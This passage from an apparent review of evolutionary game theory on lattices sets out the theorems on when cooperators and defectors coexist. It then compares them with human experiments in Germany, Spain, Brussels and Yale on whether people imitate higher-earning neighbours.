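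The restriction on dimension comes from copying that ignores payoffs. A player's strategy can be traced back to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that player copied, and so on. This trail is a random walk, and two trails merge when they meet. On a two-dimensional lattice, any two trails eventually meet, so nearby players end up with the same strategy, leaving no lasting mixture for a small payoff effect to act on. On the cubic lattice, the trails of two neighbours never meet with probability 0.66. (Durrett prints 0.64, after swapping two digits of a constant.) The theorem therefore does not cover the square lattice, which most simulations use.

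In three or more dimensions, Durrett rescaled space and time so that the shares of the strategies followed a reaction–diffusion equation. Its diffusion term spreads strategies in space, and its reaction term is the replicator equation for a changed game, as in Ohtsuki and Nowak's calculation. The theorem then gives the outcome for sufficiently small selection:

- If one strategy dominates in the changed game, it takes over.
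- If the changed game has a stable mixture, both strategies survive, in shares close to that mixture.
- If the changed game is bistable, the strategy that does better at equal shares takes over.

Under birth-death updating, the third case always favours the risk-dominant strategy. The bistable region of the well-mixed game disappears because fronts between the strategies move in a definite direction and the reaction–diffusion equation is isotropic. This limit therefore excludes fronts that favour opposite strategies in different directions, such as those in the Stag Hunt simulations at K = 0.3.

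The coexistence region also shrinks under birth-death updating, to a wedge inside the Snowdrift quarter with its tip at T = 1 and S = 0. The S = 0 line touches the wedge only at this tip, so there is no interval of coexistence along the line. Under death-birth updating, the tip moves into the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the cubic lattice with six neighbours, it lies at T = 1.2 and S = -0.2, and the S = 0 line crosses the wedge.

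If we take 0.66 as the probability that two trails never meet and use Durrett's estimate for three trails, the crossing on the cubic lattice runs from about T = 1.25 to T = 2.1. Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula, which comes from pair approximation, gives a range from 1.21 to 7 for six neighbours. The lower ends almost agree, but the upper ends differ because trails meet much more often on the cubic lattice than on a random graph. Pair approximation correctly predicts that an interval exists but greatly exaggerates its width.

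### "Selfish" and "altruistic" strategies

For games in which payoffs have a strong influence, mathematicians have used other methods. Lanchier (2015), in *Evolutionary Games on the Lattice*, calls a strategy selfish if it pays more to players who share it than to players who use the other strategy, and altruistic if it pays less. Cooperation is therefore selfish when T is below 1, and defection is selfish when S is below 0:

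| Game | Cooperation | Defection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | selfish | altruistic |
| Stag Hunt | selfish | selfish |
| Snowdrift | altruistic | altruistic |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | altruistic | selfish |

In a Stag Hunt, the more selfish strategy is the one with the larger advantage. The advantage is 1 - T for cooperation and -S for defection, so cooperation is more selfish when 1 + S exceeds T, which is the condition for cooperation to be risk dominant.

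In Lanchier's model, a player with a positive payoff passes its strategy to a random neighbour at a rate equal to that payoff. A player with a negative payoff adopts a neighbour's strategy at a rate equal to the payoff's absolute value. Adding a constant to all payoffs therefore changes the dynamics, whereas it does not under pairwise imitation.

Lanchier proves by counting payoffs that, with S = 0 and eight neighbours, defectors take over if T exceeds 7. A border defector earns at least T in total and a border cooperator earns at most 7, so every border defector outearns every border cooperator. The same argument shows that under pairwise imitation with four neighbours, defectors win above T = 3 at any noise level. The highest simulated threshold on the square lattice is 1.078, so the bound is consistent with simulations but very loose.

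Other results cover the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. Cooperators win a Stag Hunt from any positive initial density if the reward for mutual cooperation is high enough compared with the other payoffs. Cooperators and defectors can coexist if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both sufficiently negative. With eight neighbours on a two-dimensional lattice, the proof requires these payoffs to be within a factor of 1.4 of each other. If players stand in a line with two neighbours each, almost every choice of payoffs leads to ever larger domains of a single strategy. The exceptions include every game with P = 0, so this theorem doesn't settle the S = 0 line. Lanchier's simulations suggest that the more selfish strategy wins throughout the Stag Hunt, but the theorems cover only part of it.

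### Best replies and the end of bistability

The outcome of the Stag Hunt is fully known under best-response dynamics, in which players switch one at a time and only if switching would raise their own payoff. Apart from ties, this is the logit rule without noise. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2013), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, prove that the risk-dominant strategy takes over from any positive initial density on an infinite lattice of any dimension. Unlike the well-mixed version of the model, the lattice version has no bistable region.

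If cooperation is risk-dominant on a square lattice, a player with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours prefers to cooperate, so a 2×2 block of cooperators never shrinks. Defectors in the corners between nearby blocks switch to cooperation, and the blocks merge into rectangles. An isolated rectangle may stop growing, because a defector facing a straight side has only one cooperating neighbour. But a longer side is more likely to have another block close enough to restart growth. An infinite lattice is certain to contain some rectangle large enough to keep growing forever.

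A finite simulation can easily miss how the same rule behaves on an infinite lattice. Evilsizor and Lanchier prove that a rule leads to full cooperation on the infinite lattice, yet their simulation of it on a 300×300 grid, with few initial cooperators and nearly equal advantages for the two strategies, froze into separate rectangles of cooperators. The two strategies do coexist on that grid, but this is little evidence that they would on a much larger one.

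### Death-birth updating with strong selection

A second paper with the main title *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Evilsizor and Lanchier, 2015) covers death-birth updating when payoffs fully determine the competition for each site. All four payoffs must be positive, which excludes S = P = 0.

A theorem shows that coexistence is possible when mutual cooperation and mutual defection both have very small payoffs and each player's neighbourhood extends far enough. Even in the most favourable case, the two-dimensional proof requires these payoffs to be at most about 5 × 10⁻³⁴ times the others. The theorem therefore establishes that a region of coexistence exists but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size.

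The theorems also show that one strategy wins on the lattice in parts of the regions where a well-mixed population would have coexistence or bistability, so both regions are smaller on the lattice. The explicit bounds are again far from the boundaries seen in simulations. With eight neighbours, for example, T - S must be more than 55 times R - P before the general theorem guarantees that defectors win a Prisoner's Dilemma.

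The sharpest result concerns players in a line with two neighbours each, where cooperators can win some Prisoner's Dilemmas outright. Take T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, and a long row of cooperators next to a long row of defectors:

- If the border defector dies, its cooperating neighbour earns R + S = 5 and its defecting neighbour earns 2P = 4. A cooperator fills the site with probability 5/9, or 0.56.
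- If the border cooperator dies, its cooperating neighbour earns 2R = 8 and its defecting neighbour earns T + P = 7. A defector fills the site with probability 7/15, or 0.47.

The border therefore drifts towards the defectors. The theorem also covers short rows of defectors, where cooperators have worse odds, and its condition still holds for these payoffs. Under pairwise imitation the border would move the other way, because the defector at the border earns 7 and the cooperator it is compared with earns 5. A proof that space helps cooperators under one copying rule may therefore not apply to another.

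### Mixed states that exist and mixed states that form

Deterministic imitation allows exact statements about individual patterns. *Coexistence equilibria of evolutionary games on graphs under deterministic imitation dynamics* (Epperlein, Siegmund and colleagues, 2016) proves that every graph has an unchanging mixture of cooperators and defectors for some payoffs. It also constructs, for every relevant choice of payoffs, a graph with such a mixture. A familiar example is a lone defector on the square lattice, a pattern that stays unchanged when S = 0 and T is between 3/4 and 1.

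The theorem does not determine how likely a population is to reach a mixed state. The pattern with a lone defector exists at T = 0.9, but a population that starts in a different pattern may never reach it. The likelihood depends on the state's basin of attraction, the set of starting patterns that lead to it. *Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2014) defines basins for these models and fully describes the attractors for graphs on which all players are neighbours. No comparable description follows for the square lattice.

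*On Arbitrarily Long Periodic Orbits of Evolutionary Games on Graphs* (2018) proves that for any payoffs describing a social dilemma, there are graphs on which the population can repeat a cycle of arbitrary length and never settle. Švígler (2021), in *Dynamical Systems on Graphs*, notes that unchanging mixtures of cooperators and defectors are usually sensitive to the model's parameters.

*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) proves that on a ring, where each player has two neighbours, cooperators and defectors can coexist indefinitely only if T = S + 1 or T = (S + 1)/2. When T = S + 1, a cooperator and a defector at the border between long rows earn the same. When T = (S + 1)/2, a lone defector earns the same as each of its neighbours. The paper leaves grids as an open problem.

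### How much of the simulated diagrams is proved

Under imitate-the-best, the exact fractions at which payoff rankings change and the fate of a particular block need no further proof. The average share of cooperators from random starts, including the share near 0.3 in the chaotic regime, is still known only from simulation.

Very little has been proved about pairwise imitation on the square lattice. None of these theorems shows that both strategies survive in an interval around T = 1, let alone that the interval runs from 0.952 to 1.073 at K = 0.4. The peak of T_c2 at intermediate noise, the role of overlapping triangles and the directed percolation exponents also lack proofs. Cluster approximations reproduce the peak without simulation, but their errors are uncontrolled. The evidence for the interval comes from large simulations that agree with one another.

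One obstacle to proofs is that adding cooperators doesn't always help cooperation. An extra cooperator raises the payoff of any neighbouring defector, which may then convert other cooperators. Mathematicians often prove that a strategy wins by comparing the full model with a simpler one that starts with fewer players of that strategy. This works under best-response dynamics in the Stag Hunt, where another cooperating neighbour always makes cooperation more attractive. Evilsizor and Lanchier say the main difficulty in their one-dimensional proof is that extra cooperators don't always help cooperation, and the same problem arises under pairwise imitation in every dimension.

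## Experiments with people on lattices

The thresholds in the lattice models depend on the assumption that players copy neighbours who earn more. To test whether people do this, experimenters have assigned volunteers to sites on a virtual lattice and paid them according to their scores. In each round, participants choose one move to play against all their neighbours, and then usually see what those neighbours chose and earned.

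### Three Prisoner's Dilemma experiments

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports on an experiment with 400 biology students in Germany, who played in groups of 16. In fifteen groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout on a 4×4 grid with opposite edges joined. In ten control groups, players moved to new random positions every round. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. A defector facing a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator earned nothing. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, these payoffs give T = 1.5 and S = -0.5.

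Two experiments in Spain used a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, with 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for anyone facing a defector. This gives T = 10/7, or about 1.43, and S = 0. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students in Madrid on a single lattice. Defection is risk-dominant under these payoffs because T exceeds 1 + S, although they write that it is not. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 high-school students in the region around Zaragoza. Of these, 625 played on a lattice and 604 on an uneven network, where players had 2 to 16 neighbours.

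| | Germany | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | fifteen of 4×4 | one of 13×13 | one of 25×25 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 25 | 47, and later 58 | 51 |
| T and S | 1.5 and -0.5 | 1.43 and 0 | 1.43 and 0 |
| Cooperation at the start | 70% | over 50%, and later 32% | about 60% |
| Cooperation towards the end | about 15% | about 20% | about 30% |
| Control with changing neighbours | no significant difference | about 20% throughout | low from the start |

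Fixed neighbours made little difference to the final level of cooperation. The German experiment gives the clearest comparison because its control groups consisted of new players, who began at 70.6% cooperation, almost the same as the fixed groups. In Spain, the same people played the control after the first lattice game, so experience may partly explain their low starting level. Cooperation on the uneven network in Zaragoza followed almost the same curve as on the lattice, although many simulations had suggested that uneven networks should help cooperators.

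The copying rule determines how far these results contradict the models. Under pairwise imitation with four neighbours and S = 0, cooperators die out above T = 1.078 at any noise level, so they should have disappeared in the German and Zaragoza experiments. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations with eight neighbours, the upper threshold was below T = 1.4 even with self-interaction, so pairwise imitation also predicts their extinction in the Madrid experiment. People therefore cooperated more than pairwise imitation predicts.

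Imitate-the-best predicts a cooperating majority only for the Madrid experiment. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule on a 13×13 lattice, cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting conditions, never near the observed 20%. The Zaragoza payoffs fall in the chaotic regime, in which cooperators are a minority, and the German payoffs allow only small, separate clusters of cooperators. Low cooperation in the Zaragoza and German experiments is therefore weak evidence against the lattice models, and how individuals chose their moves is a better test.

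### What people respond to

In the German groups, 62% of choices at first matched the move of the highest earner in the neighbourhood, and this share rose over time. But the highest earners were nearly always defectors, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be imitating them. To account for this, researchers kept each player's sequence of moves but reassigned the players to random sites, which removes any real influence between neighbours. In Madrid, the reshuffled data contained about as much apparent imitation as the real data. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same test to the German data and found slightly more imitation than chance would produce.

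People also switched to strategies that none of their neighbours was using, which is impossible under a copying rule. Traulsen and colleagues found that defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation in 25% of 1,400 situations. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection in 28% of situations, though there were only 45 of these.

The Madrid team proposed a different rule, called moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours cooperated too. People who have just defected are unlikely to cooperate, and their chance of doing so falls slightly as they see more cooperators. In the second lattice game, 91 of the 169 players fitted this description, while 69 always or mostly defected and nine always or mostly cooperated.

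This behaviour can look like payoff copying. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little, so a player who defects because neighbours defected also seems to be reacting to a low score. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) separated the two explanations by grouping the German decisions according to how many neighbours had cooperated. Within each group, the size of the payoff difference no longer helped predict who would switch. Simulated players who followed the conditional rule also appeared to respond to payoffs, but simulated payoff copiers did not reproduce the conditional pattern. In Zaragoza, where players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, these payoffs did not predict the players' next moves either.

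It is less clear whether people use the rule to reciprocate with particular partners. In the Madrid control, the response reversed, and conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again when more neighbours had cooperated. The German players responded in much the same way whether their neighbours stayed or changed.

The best evidence that payoffs do matter comes from *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020). In this experiment, nine groups of 16 people in Brussels played 50 rounds on 4×4 lattices, with T = 1.25 and S = -0.25. Five groups saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, and four saw only the moves. Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both treatments, but people who could see earnings reacted more strongly to large payoff differences. In the fitted model, an extra 10 points in the payoff difference multiplied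 the odds of switching by about 1.9 when earnings were visible and 1.3 when they were hidden.

The second figure shows that players who could not see their neighbours' earnings still seemed to respond to them, the side effect that the 2014 comparison describes. Only the additional response among players who could see earnings can be due to seeing them, and Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that it may be emotional rather than a deliberate attempt to copy success. Their analysis treats each decision as a separate data point, although each person made 50 decisions and there were only nine groups. The very small p-values therefore overstate how certain the difference is.

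### What happens to the thresholds

The Brussels data show how such behaviour would affect the critical temptations. Grujić and Lenaerts fitted a linear rule to the choices. For players who could see earnings, the probability of cooperating is roughly

0.18 + 0.35m + 0.027n,

where m is 1 if the player cooperated in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of neighbours who cooperated. If a share x of all players cooperates, the average of n is 4x on any network where everyone has four neighbours. The share therefore settles where

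x = 0.18 + 0.35x + 0.027 × 4x,

which gives x = 0.33. The agreement with the observed level is no test of the rule, since the fit used the same data. But the calculation does show that, under a linear rule like this one, the arrangement of links has no effect at all on average cooperation. A lattice, a random graph with four neighbours each and a population that reshuffles every round all settle at the same value.

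In moody conditional cooperation, n has a stronger effect after cooperation than after defection, so average cooperation also depends on how often cooperators are neighbours. This seems to matter little in practice. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reports that simulated populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reach the same level of cooperation when well mixed as on very different networks. In the 2012 reanalysis of the German data, Grujić and colleagues simulated three rules with values fitted to people's choices. A fixed lattice was no better for cooperation than changing neighbours under any of these rules, even when the lattice was much larger. The lattice helped only when players imitated the best without error.

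The linear rule does not include the temptation T. If people followed this rule with the same coefficients at every T, the counts of cooperating neighbours that produce thresholds such as 4/3 and 3/2 would be irrelevant. Neither strategy could take over completely, because a defector surrounded by defectors would still cooperate 18% of the time. There would be no absorbing states, so T_c1 and T_c2 would not exist.

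However, the coefficients are unlikely to stay the same. People surrounded by defectors cooperated much less in the German experiment, where doing so cost them money, than in the two Spanish ones, where it cost nothing. The German instructions also described the moves as cooperative or non-cooperative, while the Spanish ones used colours, so the payoffs may not be the only cause. If T changes people's willingness to cooperate, average cooperation may still fall as T rises, but the models' thresholds can't be used to predict where or how steeply.

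### Fixed networks that sustained cooperation

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs under which a network should not be expected to help cooperation. In their game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. They tested whether cooperation lasts when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k, the condition for cooperators to take over under death-birth updating with weak selection.

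The players were on rings rather than square lattices. In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6, which corresponds to T = 1.2 and S = -0.2. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round. A second experiment, with 1,163 people online, combined b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours. Over the second half of its 15 rounds, cooperation was stable where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, k, and kept falling elsewhere. Cooperators formed clusters only where b/c exceeded k.

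For games without a simple benefit and cost, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with a more general ratio. With R = 1 and P = 0, it becomes

(1 + T - S)/(T - 1 - S).

On the S = 0 line, this ratio exceeds k when T is below (k + 1)/(k - 1), which is 5/3 with four neighbours and 9/7 with eight. Ohtsuki and Nowak calculated that, with four neighbours and death-birth updating, the share of cooperators falls below one half when T rises above 5/3.

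| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Condition met? | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 4 | no | fell to about 15% |
| Madrid | 5.67 | 8 | no | fell to about 20% |
| Zaragoza lattice | 5.67 | 4 | yes | fell to about 30% |
| Brussels | 5 | 4 | yes | fell to 30–40% |
| Yale rings | 6 | 2 | yes | stayed high |

The condition explains the German and Madrid results but not those from Zaragoza and Brussels. Rand and colleagues note that Zaragoza had only one session on each network, and suggest that high-school students may experiment more. Spontaneous switching breaks up clusters, which raises the ratio needed. In the online games that met the condition, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time. At that rate, a network with four neighbours per player requires a ratio above 4.99. The Brussels ratio of 5 was barely above that threshold,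 so the result there is not decisive evidence against the condition, but it does show that the simple condition is unreliable close to its boundary.

The ring experiments are good evidence that payoffs and fixed neighbours can jointly affect cooperation, but weaker evidence that people copy high earners. When b/c exceeds k, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour still makes a profit, and Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. The results also don't support the thresholds for pairwise imitation, because in the weak-selection calculation cooperators die out under that rule at every b/c ratio.

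### Safe and better-paying choices in coordination games

For the Stag Hunt, the relevant experiments use coordination games in which the safe choice, rather than the better-paying one, is risk-dominant.

In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) had people repeatedly play a coordination game in threes, with a better-paying choice and a safe one. Fixed groups of three quickly settled on the better-paying choice. When players interacted with their neighbours around a circle, they eventually settled on the safe one, as best-reply models predict. The results probably differ because a fixed group can reach an agreement by itself, while on a circle each player's neighbours also have to consider someone outside that player's group.

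*Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 1998), by the same economists, compared a circle with a lattice. People on the lattice chose the better-paying equilibrium less often than people on a circle with the same number of neighbours, although both groups received identical instructions. On the circle, the number of neighbours had no long-run effect. The arrangement of players therefore made a clear difference, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. In most simulated Stag Hunt maps, the lattice favours the better joint outcome, but these maps assume payoff copying and cover few games in which defection is strongly risk-dominant.

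How players meet may also matter. In a 1999 experiment, each player met only one of two neighbours in each period, and play did not settle mostly on the safe choice.

### The untested range around T = 1

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments described here all have T between 1.2 and 2. Rand and colleagues varied T within one design, but only over that range, and S changed at the same time. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, an experiment in which people could also move around a grid, again used T = 1.5 and S = -0.5. The coordination games have T below 1, but their other payoffs and procedures also differ, so comparing them with the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments does not isolate the effect of moving T across 1. None of these experiments used T between 0.940 and 1.078, the range where pairwise imitation with four neighbours and S = 0 can produce coexistence.

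A 4×4 grid with joined edges is too small to reveal a phase transition, even with suitable payoffs. No two players are more than four steps apart, so correlated regions have no room to grow as T approaches a threshold. A single player's switch also changes the share of cooperators by about six percentage points. The larger lattices in Madrid and Zaragoza avoid this problem, but each had only one group of players, so they give little idea of how much results vary between groups.

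The number of rounds is an even tighter limit. Cooperation was still falling when the German groups stopped after 25 rounds. Simulations near a threshold often need 10,000 steps or more, and that many rounds would take over two days without a break at the 20 seconds allowed per round in Zaragoza.

*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the Zaragoza data with a model in which people weigh selfishness against conformity. It concludes that this balance can place human groups near a critical point. But the critical point comes from the fitted model, and the data contain only one value of T. Direct evidence would require experiments at several values of T on either side of the predicted transition, with several large groups at each value.
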